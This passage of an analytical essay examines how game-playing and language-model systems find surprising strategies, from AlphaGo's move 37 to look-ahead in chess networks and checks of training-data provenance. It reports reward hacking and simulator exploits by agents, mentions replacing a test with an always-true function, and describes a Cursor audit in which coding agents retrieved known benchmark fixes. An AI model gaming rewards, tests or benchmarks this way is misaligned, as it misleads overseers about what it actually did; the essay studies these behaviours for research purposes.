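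DeepMind could separate these contributions. For one move against Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues show the value network's immediate estimates, the search averages from the value network alone and from rollouts alone, the prior probabilities from the network trained on human games, and the share of search visits each candidate move received. The same data for move 37 would show how much of its value was visible before the search began.

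Bailey also asks whether the move was inevitable, and considers two versions of the question. If DeepMind had retrained AlphaGo from scratch, chance would have affected which positions the network saw, which opponents it met and which moves it tried. The new program might never have explored such moves in self-play, and so might never have learned their value.

The random moves in the value network's training make this less likely than it sounds. About one game in 450 had its random move at turn 37, or about 67,000 of the 30 million games. With about 325 points still empty then, roughly 200 of those games would have had a stone placed where AlphaGo played move 37 against Lee, though the surrounding positions would have been different. If the version that played Lee was trained the same way, its value network was trained on many positions with a stone where neither people nor the self-play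 network would put one.

In the second version of the question, the trained program stays the same and only the game is replayed. The value network would produce the same evaluation, as Bailey says, but the rollouts would differ, and the search might never sample the move. She found nothing in the published design that guarantees AlphaGo evaluates every legal move. The formula does imply that it would, given unlimited time, because the bonus for an untried move keeps growing. But a single trial is not enough for the move to be chosen, and in the invented example one lost rollout delayed the next trial by millions of simulations. Bailey's answer, that AlphaGo could easily have played something else, therefore still holds. Rerunning the search a thousand times from the same position would give an estimate of how often it does so.

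Later programs provide a separate check on the move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) examined the game with KataGo, the superhuman program that Shin and colleagues used to score professional play. KataGo would have exchanged one other pair of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit.

KataGo's main developer goes further in *What was so great about Move 37*, reporting that a recent KataGo network, before any search, gives the move a probability of about 25 per cent, 2,500 times the figure from AlphaGo's model of human play. The developer adds that the position contains no sharp tactics that calculation could resolve. The likely continuations are easy to see, and the hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be useful 50 or 100 moves later. No player or program can calculate that far, so the choice depends on trained judgement. This supports Bailey's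 view that most of the move's value came from self-play.

KataGo's analysis also suggests that the move was less decisive than its reputation. David Silver recalls that it made a beautiful pattern which ended up winning the game, and Google DeepMind calls it "pivotal". According to KataGo's developer, however, modern programs' estimate of who is ahead barely changes with move 37 or the moves just after it, and both players had other options that were about equally good. Another contributor to the discussion describes it as very good but not the best move available, and says that KataGo rates Lee's reply as the best one. This evidence deserves more weight than Silver's and DeepMind's accounts because it compares the move with its alternatives. Their accounts depend on AlphaGo having won the game, and it won four of the five games, most of them without a comparable move.

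So a human player would very rarely have made the move, but it was only slightly better than ordinary play, or perhaps no better. If professionals would often have chosen one of the equally good alternatives, move 37 scores only a few bits of optimization power when moves are weighted by how often people play them.

Observers at the time also saw long-range planning in move 37. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, points out that AlphaGo had made an odd-looking probe at move 15, much earlier than professionals would, and that moves 29 and 37 made the probe work. AlphaGo keeps only the relevant part of its search tree from one turn to the next and stores no separate plan, so this sequence doesn't show that it had prepared the shoulder hit 22 moves in advance. Earlier moves will often look far-sighted when a program looks for the best use of the stones already on the board.

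### Lee Sedol's move 78

Three days later, in game four, Lee was losing when he placed a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre of the board. Move 78 turned the game, the only one Lee won. It astonished other professionals as much as move 37 had, and one called it divine. In its statement, Google gave it the same probability as move 37, 1 in 10,000.

AlphaGo had not changed in the meantime, so the same search that had produced one move at these odds now had to respond to another. A post in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* reports one of the developers as saying that the same version would play the whole match.

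AlphaGo uses the human-trained priors for its opponent's moves as well as its own. A contributor to *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016) inferred that Lee's wedge had such a low prior that few simulations would have included it before he played it. The published formula suggests a slightly different account. It values untried moves as if the game were even, and Lee's ordinary moves looked considerably worse than that for him, so the search should have tried the wedge early. After one bad result, though, the low prior would have kept the search from returning to it for a long time. On either account, AlphaGo would have examined Lee's best chance much less thoroughly than the moves people usually play.

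That can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo had time to search again after the stone was played and still chose a poor reply. At move 79 it estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent, and the estimate did not collapse until move 87. The search was therefore overvaluing positions that were already going wrong.

Later analysis also found fault with move 78. Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that Redmond reviewed the game carefully and concluded within a day that the move "didn't actually work". In a forum thread from two years later, *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move”* (2018), a strong amateur agrees that it fails if Black answers correctly, and names the point where AlphaGo should have played. That answer was hard to find. When another user in the thread had the open-source program Leela Zero play out the position,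 its first replies matched AlphaGo's. The move may still have been Lee's best choice, as one contributor to *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* argues. The contributor adds that it was the most complicated move available and the most likely to make AlphaGo go wrong.

Move 78 thus worked against AlphaGo but probably would not have worked against perfect play. Similarly, a coding agent's trick that defeats one grader may fail against the next. An observer who scores a strategy by its outcome should say which opponent or grader it was used against.

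A probability of 1 in 10,000 is little evidence of how a move was found. AlphaGo's move and Lee's both had that probability, although one was played by a program and the other by a person. Lee may have found his by reading ahead, recognising a shape or gambling in a lost position, and the probability is the same in each case. People do play moves that a model of human play rates as very unlikely, and over many turns and games some of those moves will succeed.

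### What the move can show

Lee said that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that merely calculated probabilities, and that this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Whether or not the move was creative, it did come from calculating probabilities. AlphaGo's search was in its code and its published design. No move could have added meaningful evidence that the program was searching, because that was practically certain before the game started.

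The case is more useful as a worked example, because both the search and the model of human play are known. An observer with only the game record could use move 37 to judge whether the player looks ahead. One alternative to search is the human-trained network choosing moves at random according to its own probabilities, which would play move 37 once in 10,000 times. If AlphaGo with its search would nearly always play the move in this position, seeing it would multiply the odds in favour of search over this alternative by nearly 10,000. Bailey's analysis suggests that AlphaGo might not play it so reliably, which would lower that figure.

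If the alternative is the recent KataGo network, choosing in the same way and also without search, the move appears one time in four, so seeing it multiplies the odds of search by at most four. The move looks equally strange to people in both comparisons, but it is strong evidence against a player that only imitates people and weak evidence against one that has learned from millions of games which positions tend to win.

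AlphaGo had a network of the second kind, which learned through self-play and beat Pachi without looking ahead. Neither Google's statement nor DeepMind's page gives the probability this network assigned to move 37, the number an outside observer would most need. If the network already favoured the shoulder hit, the move would have been very weak evidence that AlphaGo was searching.

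## Game-playing learners: selection in training or search at the moment of choice

AlphaGo looked ahead because DeepMind had built a tree search into it. Many other systems learn games without a tree search. In these systems, a policy network alone chooses each action, and nothing in the program tries out moves in advance. They also find strategies that surprise the people who train them.

### The boat race

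In 2016 OpenAI was testing reinforcement learning on racing games, including the motorboat game CoastRunners. Most people try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean good racing, so it used the score as the reward.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players, even though it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

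Imitation and chance are easy to rule out. OpenAI points out that an agent trained to copy people would have tried to complete the course, because nearly everyone does. Chance doesn't explain a loop that the agent keeps up and that raises its average score. It is harder to tell whether the behavior came from selection in training or from search at decision time. As DeepMind (2020) observes, rewarding the targets made circling the optimal policy, so a perfect planner would also have circled in the lagoon.

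The timing of the circle doesn't require planning, though it is the part of the behaviour that looks most like it. A boat that circles too fast arrives before the targets are back, and one that circles too slowly wastes time, so training would favour the right speed even if the network never predicted when a target would reappear.

The main evidence for selection in training is the agent's design. OpenAI describes an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and mentions no planning component. OpenAI doesn't report how many games the agent played before the boat settled into its loop in the lagoon. A record of those games would have helped, because a loop that developed from shorter, clumsier detours would point to gradual selection.

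The strategy is also less unusual than it seems, because the human players were presumably trying to win the race. Someone told to collect as many points as possible might well have stayed in the lagoon too.

### How a rare action becomes common

A simplified learner shows how reward can do this without any foresight. Suppose a boat either races, for a reward of 1.0, or circles, for a reward of 1.2. It circles with probability p, which depends on a single adjustable number s through p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). Policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, adjusts s in the direction that raises the average reward:

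average change in s = learning rate × p × (1 − p) × (1.2 − 1.0)

The factor p appears because reward can strengthen circling only in games where the boat happens to circle, so training hardly changes the behavior while it is rare. With a learning rate of 0.1, the average number of updates is roughly as follows.

| Starting probability of circling | Updates to reach 1% | From 1% to 50% | From 50% to 90% |
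|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 45,000 | 5,400 | 660 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 495,000 | 5,400 | 660 |

Someone who checked on this boat occasionally would see it race for a very long time and then suddenly start circling. A strategy that is ten times rarer at the start takes about ten times as long to become common.

Real training adjusts millions of numbers at once, and complicated strategies rarely appear in a single step. An agent that already knows how to climb a ramp is much more likely to stumble on a trick that begins with climbing one.

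### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) provides the best record of such a process. In this OpenAI experiment, two teams of one to three simulated agents played hide-and-seek in a square arena with boxes, ramps and walls that they could push around or lock in place. A game lasted 240 moves, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. After that, the hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team received any reward for touching an object.

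Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives the number of games before each new strategy.

| Games played (approximate) | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls |
| 100 million | Seekers push a ramp against the fort and climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
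| 390 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes ("box surfing") |
| 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes before the seekers can use them |

Box surfing surprised the researchers. A seeker pushed a box next to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, jumped onto the box and rode it across the arena, looking over the walls. Dharna and colleagues quote the researchers' explanation that this worked because the simulation let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were on the ground. The hiders also found flaws in the simulation. They learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the game.

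The agents learned by playing each other and had no human games to copy. In its post about the experiment, OpenAI says it did not know its environment allowed some of these strategies. The training method was a form of policy gradient, and the design included no search. However, each agent had a memory of what it had seen during the game, so the network could in principle have learned to plan.

The timing suggests that box surfing came from selection in training. The seekers faced locked ramps for about 280 million games before they learned it, and the researchers had begun to suspect that nothing more would happen. A planner that understood the simulation would not have needed so many games. But the delay is weaker evidence about whether the trained agents plan, because even a planner must first learn how its world works, and few would expect an agent standing on a box to be able to move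 it.

OpenAI also trained agents with a different reward, given for reaching situations they had rarely been in before. These agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose and built nothing like a fort. Having objects to move was therefore not enough to produce forts, which agents built when doing so improved their results in the game.

OpenAI also gave the trained hide-and-seek agents new tasks to test skills they should have acquired, and compared them with agents that had learned from exploration alone and agents with no prior training. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on many of the tasks. They could position objects precisely to build a shelter, but needed a lot more training to use that skill elsewhere. OpenAI thinks the skills were too entangled with the game in which the agents had learned them.

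Bowen Baker, one of the experiment's designers, told Quanta Magazine that a newly learned skill is like a beneficial mutation that the team keeps, which puts pressure on the other side to adapt. In the same article, the computer scientist Marc Toussaint asked whether such work aims to imitate evolution, which fits a creature to one niche, or the ability of people and higher animals to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. The agents' disappointing results on new tasks suggest that they were closer to creatures fitted to one niche, but this isn't conclusive because a system could plan well only inside the game.

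### Search that happens before the game

Selection in training and search can also be parts of the same process. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and was trained without human games. Silver and colleagues recorded which corner sequences it used during self-play. After ten hours it preferred a weak move. After 47 hours it preferred the "3-3 invasion", which professionals also play often, and later it preferred a variation that people had not known.

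AlphaGo Zero chose every practice move with a tree search of 1,600 simulations. Training then adjusted its network to predict what the search would choose, and the improved network made the next round of searching better. When Silver and colleagues made a larger version of the network play without search, it rated 3,055, nearly as high as the 3,144 of the full AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion. With search, it rated 5,185. Someone who watched only the network play might well think it was looking ahead, although it was relying on what it had learned from millions of earlier searches.

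The poker program Libratus calculated its strategy partly before the match and partly during play. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, explain that the program first played simulated games against itself. At its own decisions, it calculated what different bets would have earned and kept a running total, called regret, of how much better or worse each would have done than its current mixture of bets. Bets with higher regret became more likely. Libratus usually followed the resulting strategy in the first two rounds of betting. From the third round at the latest, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand while the opponent waited. The enormous bets that unsettled professionals could therefore have come from either calculation, depending on the round.

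Calculating during the hand improved its play considerably. Against the best earlier poker program, the precomputed strategy alone roughly broke even, while the version that also calculated during play won an average of 0.063 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets).

Libratus itself computed when to make a huge bet, though the option may have come from earlier programs, because most of the bet sizes it could choose from were based on a rough analysis of what those programs had bet. It did not learn from human games, and Brown and Sandholm say that, to a first approximation, it did not try to exploit its opponents. They also describe no neural network in it. The published design therefore does not fit the account by Dharna and colleagues, who call Libratus a neural-network program and suggest that it exploited human expectations.

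### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

In policy-gradient training, the algorithm uses reward to adjust the network after the network has acted, strengthening whatever computation led to the rewarded action. That computation need not involve any thought of reward. For this reason, Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) against the natural explanation that the boat circled because it wanted points.

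Turner's example is an agent whose trainer presses a button each time the agent puts rubbish in a bin. The agent's network is processing rubbish and bins while it works, so training strengthens its responses to those. If the agent later learns that the button exists and what it does, it still has no particular reason to press the button, because training never strengthened any thoughts about doing so. On this view, the boat may have acquired only a set of responses to water, walls and targets.

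Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied beneath the essay that training favours whatever earns the most reward. If a system understands its situation well enough, it will tend to earn more by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by simply trying to do the task. Training should therefore push it towards choosing actions that way over time.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Turner is right that an agent can earn high reward without representing reward, and the hide-and-seek agents show how far training can go without any obvious need for such a representation. Christiano's argument depends on the agent having something to gain from thinking about the reward itself. An agent playing CoastRunners has very little to gain, because steering towards targets and trying to score points lead to nearly the same behaviour. An agent that knows how people will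 grade its work has much more to gain.

Turner's argument doesn't apply to a program like AlphaGo, whose built-in search explicitly looks for moves that lead to a win. And a network whose computation never involves reward may still look ahead to something else, such as a checkmate. Researchers can find out whether it does only by examining the network while it chooses a move.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

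In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. They removed the program's tree search, so the network processes each position only once to choose a move. It has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Without search, it still reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess.

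Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker network did not, since these were the most likely to need look-ahead. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player moves again. The network keeps separate internal activity for each square of the board, so they could look for traces of the player's second move on the square where the piece would land.

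In their first test, they ran the network on a slightly different position, such as one with an extra piece, and copied the activity of one square at a time from that run into the original. In the tenth layer, doing this to the landing square of the player's *second* move cut the log odds of the correct *first* move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Of the 61 squares left after also excluding the landing square of the first move and the square where the two positions differed, the most sensitive gave an average drop of only 0.55.

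Jenner and colleagues next looked for how information about the later move reaches the earlier one. These networks pass information between squares through components called attention heads. In one head, the researchers set to zero the single number that governs the flow from the later move's landing square to the earlier move's. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 connections in that head together had a much smaller effect.

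They also trained a simple decoder, or probe, to read the later move from the network's activity. It identified the landing square with 92 per cent accuracy. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random settings reached only 15 per cent, so the probe was not working out the move by itself.

These results are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They don't show that the network compares options, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge, because they followed only one line of play in each puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), a follow-up on the same network, reports evidence that it considers several lines, up to seven moves ahead in some positions.

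The network learned to predict the results of tree searches that an earlier version of Leela had run, so its training rewarded it for reaching the conclusions of a search. A network trained only on wins and losses might not have learned the same thing.

### A planned route in Sokoban

A second experiment removes that doubt. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that had learned the game from reward alone, with no built-in search and no examples of search to copy. The network has a memory and processes the board three times before each move.

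Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these directions form a map of the agent's intended route. The map became more accurate when the agent had extra time to compute before moving. It also emerged in training at about the same point that the agent became able to solve more levels when given that time.

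They then changed the agent's internal map in levels with a short route and a long one. They added the pattern of activity that represents "the agent will not step here" to the squares on the short route, and strengthened the representation of the long route. The agent then usually took the long route. Damaging a representation, as in the chess experiments, shows that the network needs it. Replacing one route with another and seeing the agent follow it is stronger evidence, because merely disrupting the network would not produce a coherent alternative.

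Bush and colleagues conclude that the network's method resembles a search that extends routes from the boxes and the targets at the same time. Selection in training therefore produced search at the moment of choice in this network. Both explanations can be true of the same system, so a history of reward does not by itself show that a system has only habits.

### When habit overrides look-ahead

Finding look-ahead in a network doesn't show that the look-ahead controls what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) re-examined the Leela network by reading off the move it would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer gave the correct move but the final layer gave a wrong one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solved under the same selection criteria.

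The network was still looking ahead in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could identify the player's next move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, and cutting the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found still made the correct first move less likely. Almost half of the puzzles led to checkmate, and 87 per cent of the solutions involved giving up material, but in 68 per cent of cases the network played a quiet move instead.

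Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a habit of safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. When they shifted the network's activity away from concern about the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. The same shift also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved in a general set. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making the network play more boldly where bold play works, rather than from recovering an answer it had already found.

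An observer who saw only the moves would misjudge this network. Its quiet move looks like the product of habit, and it is, but the network had also found the sacrifice. This is another reason why ordinary behaviour is weak evidence against look-ahead.

More recently, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained an agent to find food and water and avoid predators in a large grid world. Nothing in its training rewarded planning, although one objective required it to keep track of its own position. A decoder could use the network's memory to predict where the agent would be 50 to 100 steps later, which they take as a strong sign of planning. It may be, but an agent acting from habit would also be predictable from where it is and what it usually does. The paper describes no experiment that changed the predicted route to see whether the agent followed,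 and the Sokoban result is convincing because it included that kind of test.

### From memorised plans to planning on the spot

In their dialogue, Gillen and mattmacdermott disagree about what such systems become as they improve. At one end of a spectrum Gillen describes, a program repeats a memorised sequence of actions. Further along, it has memorised more general patterns, so it can handle new situations that resemble old ones. At the far end, it works backwards from a target outcome and chooses each action afresh. He expects a system capable of original research to be near that end, because research keeps presenting obstacles that no memorised pattern fits. Such a system must also detect gaps in its information and fill them, and he sees no reason why it would do so only in research.

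mattmacdermott accepts the spectrum but doubts that ability moves a system along it. In the AI systems he knows, becoming more capable mostly means having stored the results of more computation. Evaluations, behaviours and habits of thought then combine into something that looks like the pursuit of a goal, without any more searching inside. He also separates how much a system knows from how much of that knowledge it uses in planning, so his imagined AI researcher could know how to hack into a server and still never do it.

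The game-playing systems give some support to each account. AlphaGo Zero's network fits mattmacdermott's account, since it nearly matched an older program that used search without using any itself. But adding search still raised its rating by more than 2,000 points, and the Sokoban network learned to plan its routes although it wasn't explicitly trained to. The chess network both looks ahead and tends to play safe, and either can determine its move, so it is hard to place at a single point on a spectrum.

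Part of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. Gillen defines it by behaviour, so a system plans if it keeps moving toward an outcome when someone puts new obstacles in its way. mattmacdermott objects to inferring a method from success at some tasks and then using that method to predict success at others. The hide-and-seek agents are a reason for his caution. Seeing them build shelters and ride boxes would lead an observer to expect that they could handle objects well in other tasks, but mostly they could not.

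## Checking whether the strategy was already in the training data

The agents that learned hide-and-seek had no human games to copy, whereas developers train language models on a large part of the public internet. When people say that nobody has seen a model's strategy before, they usually know only that they and their colleagues haven't seen it. The strategy may still be in a forum post, a bug report or a student's homework that none of them has read.

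*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data of the open model OLMo 2 32B contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Reading them all at 250 words a minute, without a break, would take more than 20,000 years, so researchers have to use computers to check for a strategy. They can search for the exact text, search for the idea, estimate which documents influenced the model, or train a second model without the relevant material.

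### Searching for the exact text

*Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine for exact strings in collections of trillions of tokens. Before any search, the engine sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. Finding a phrase among 4.6 trillion tokens then takes about 42 comparisons, since each one halves the range left to search.

OLMoTrace uses this engine to compare a model's answer with everything the model was trained on. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the training data, and keeps those least likely to match by chance. It estimates that likelihood by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in each passage, so long passages with rare words rank as the most distinctive. The whole process takes about four and a half seconds per answer.

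In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. The tool found one step of the calculation, the number of ways to choose four things from ten, verbatim in the training data. This step is standard, and a model that had learned the formula could have produced it without seeing this instance. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of the output.

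Exact search also misses copies that differ only slightly, for example by a renamed variable. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, use a standard scale with four kinds of copied code: copies that differ only in layout and comments, copies with renamed variables, copies with added or deleted statements, and entirely different code that does the same job. Their search tool tolerates renaming, but they did not attempt the last two kinds, because such code may be a reworking of one source or a generalisation from many. An agent that replaces a test with a function that always returns "true" could have learned the trick from a tutorial even if the tutorial and the agent's code have no lines in common.

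### Searching for the idea

Newer search engines can find text despite some changes in wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searches trillion-token corpora in about a tenth of a second and matches words with similar meanings, though it works less well when one whole phrase replaces another.

To find the same idea in different words, researchers convert each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar content have similar embeddings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) embedded all the data used in the later stages of training the open model Olmo 3 and a 1 per cent sample of its pretraining data. They compared these texts with the problems in two programming benchmarks, then used a language model to check whether the closest matches posed the same task or supplied the key insight.

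Spiesberger and colleagues found such a match for all the problems in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. Olmo's developers had already filtered their data to remove benchmark problems. When the researchers applied standard filters from several developers to the matches, no single filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of them.

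The search also had to go deep, so finding no match in the first few results is weak evidence that a strategy was absent from the training data. Only 28 per cent of the CodeForces problems had a true match as their single closest text, but 76 per cent had one among the 100 closest texts in each dataset. Even 76 per cent is probably too low, since the search left out most of the pretraining data and the judge missed some matches that people recognised.

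A model can also benefit from training material that doesn't contain the particular answer. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the puzzles in the reasoning benchmark MuSR. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, even though the model had not seen the other half in any form during this training.

Searching for a strategy also requires deciding what counts as the same idea. Almost any strategy is new if described in enough detail and has a precedent if described loosely enough. AlphaGo's move 37 was new as a fifth-line shoulder hit in that position, but Go players had been making shoulder hits for centuries. The investigator should therefore choose the description before searching, at the level of detail that made the strategy seem surprising.

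### Estimating which documents mattered

A search finds documents that resemble the output, whether or not they affected the model. Influence functions try to measure the effect itself. They estimate how much worse the model would do on a given piece of text, the query, if a particular document had been missing from its training:

influence = (gradient for the query) × H⁻¹ × (gradient for the document)

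Each gradient is a long list of numbers that shows how small changes to the network's parameters would change its error on that text. If the two lists point in similar directions, training on the document also improved the model on the query. H describes how the error on the training data curves as the parameters change, and it corrects for some parameters being much easier to move than others. In a large model H is too big to compute, so every practical method approximates it.

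In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three of these approximations on small language models. They chose properties they could filter out of the training text, such as a grammatical construction or a fact about the world, and trained one model with the relevant sentences and one without. They then took cases that only the first model got right and checked whether the influence estimates pointed to the sentences they had filtered out.

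The three methods were best at recovering sentences of the form "there are few cars", which made up as much as 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked results. For facts, the share of relevant sentences never exceeded 35 per cent. When the fact was that Paris is the capital of France, most of the results mentioned Paris or France but not both. On one construction, a keyword search did better than all three methods.

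Different methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Influence estimates are therefore best used to suggest which documents to remove in an actual retraining.

### Training a model without the material

The most direct check is for the developer to remove every document that describes the strategy and retrain the model. If the retrained model no longer uses the strategy, it needed those documents, and if it still does, it can find the strategy some other way.

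Sindlinger and colleagues found that removing relevant sentences from the training data nearly eliminated a grammatical ability but left much factual knowledge intact. Their largest model preferred the correct sentence in 86 per cent of pairs that tested words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative. A second model, trained without sentences that used such words in this way, scored 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The model trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 of the facts they tested, and the model trained without the supporting sentences still got about 400 of these right.

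Some of the 400 probably survived because the filter missed unusual wordings, and others because a model can guess a fact from related ones. Similarly, if an investigator removes every known description of a coding exploit and the model still uses it, the model may have worked it out, or the data may still contain a description that the filter didn't recognise.

The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which also studies how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of GPU time to check its influence estimates by retraining. For a leading commercial model, each comparison would require repeating one of the most expensive computations in the world, and only the developer has the data to do it.

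### What a failed search is worth

The value of finding nothing depends on how likely the search was to find a source if there was one. Let p be the probability, before searching, that the strategy is somewhere in the training data, and s the probability that the search would find it if so. After a search that finds nothing:

probability that the strategy is absent = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p × s)

The largest exact-text search so far covers only part of the web. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an index of 46 terabytes of text, while the full Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds about 1,000 terabytes. Suppose p is 50 per cent and the strategy, if present, appears only once in the archive, with an equal chance of being anywhere in it. Then s is about 4.6 per cent, and a failed search raises the probability of absence from 50 per cent to about 51 per cent. Raising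 it to 95 per cent would require a search that could find about 95 per cent of existing sources. If there were 20 independent copies instead of one, a failed search of the current index would raise the probability to about 72 per cent. These figures assume that the copies use the exact words the investigator searched for.

Checking is harder for a closed model because outsiders can't search its training data. Anyone can use infini-gram's *API Endpoint* to search OLMo's data and public sets such as RedPajama and the Pile, but a commercial developer may also have used licensed books, private code, text generated by other models or exercises written by contractors. If the strategy appears in an open collection, a closed model probably saw it too, but its absence there is very weak evidence that the model didn't.

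### Answers that nobody had published

Sometimes there is a better reason than a failed search to believe that an answer was new. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to move every point of a space to another point. If a certain quantity, the Jacobian determinant, is the same non-zero number everywhere, such a map can be reversed near each point. The conjecture was that another polynomial map then reverses it over the whole space.

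In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional map that meets the Jacobian conjecture's condition but sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*).

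Anyone can check the map with a short calculation, so any mathematician who found it on the public internet could have used it to settle a famous problem. It is therefore very unlikely that the map was in the training data without anyone noticing. This reasoning doesn't apply to most strategies. For example, a new way to cheat on a unit test could appear online without anyone drawing attention to it.

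However, the map can be built from classical material, as the mathematician Terence Tao shows in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog What's new. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the linear polynomial, so three different starting pairs give the same product. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) arrives at essentially the same map by taking the polynomial x + x²y and trying the simplest way to extend it to three variables. A geometric explanation, also found using AI, appeared within a day of the announcement, according to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026).

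These reconstructions came afterwards and don't show which route Fable took, but they do show that familiar tools were enough. Tao also argues that brute force would be very unlikely to find such a map, because more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel at once. So the model can't have copied the answer and is unlikely to have found it by chance, but it may well have combined techniques it learned from people.

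An answer can also have a human source even if it appears in no public text. Suppose a research group describes an unpublished result to a commercial model while asking for help with it. Months later, the model's developer announces that its agents have found the same result in a public database.

The result could have reached the agents through training, if the developer trains on users' conversations, or through an employee who had read the group's chats. If the developer can rule out both, either the agents found the result independently, which can easily happen when groups look for similar patterns in similar databases, or people steered them towards it.

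No search of public text could distinguish between these explanations, because the group's work would be missing from it either way. The agents' instructions and logs would be much more useful, because they would show whether the agents started with all the data or with a hint about where to look.

### Answers looked up during the task

A model can also copy a solution it never saw in training. Agents with access to the internet or a project's files can find an answer while they work, and anyone who sees only the final code may mistake it for an original solution.

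In June 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, published an audit of this behaviour, which Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. The audit used SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real bugs in public software. People had already fixed these bugs, so the answers were often online. A second model read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, without knowing which had passed, and judged whether the agent had worked out the fix or retrieved it. In 63 per cent of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix. Usually it found the corrected code on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9 per cent of all runs, it searched the project's stored history for the later change that had repaired the bug.

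Cursor then removed the project history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

If the audited runs passed at the published rate, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in about 400 of them, but it solved only about 100 fewer tasks when the sources were closed off. It could apparently have solved the problem itself in most of the runs where it looked up the answer. Finding that an agent copied a solution is therefore not evidence that it couldn't have found one itself.

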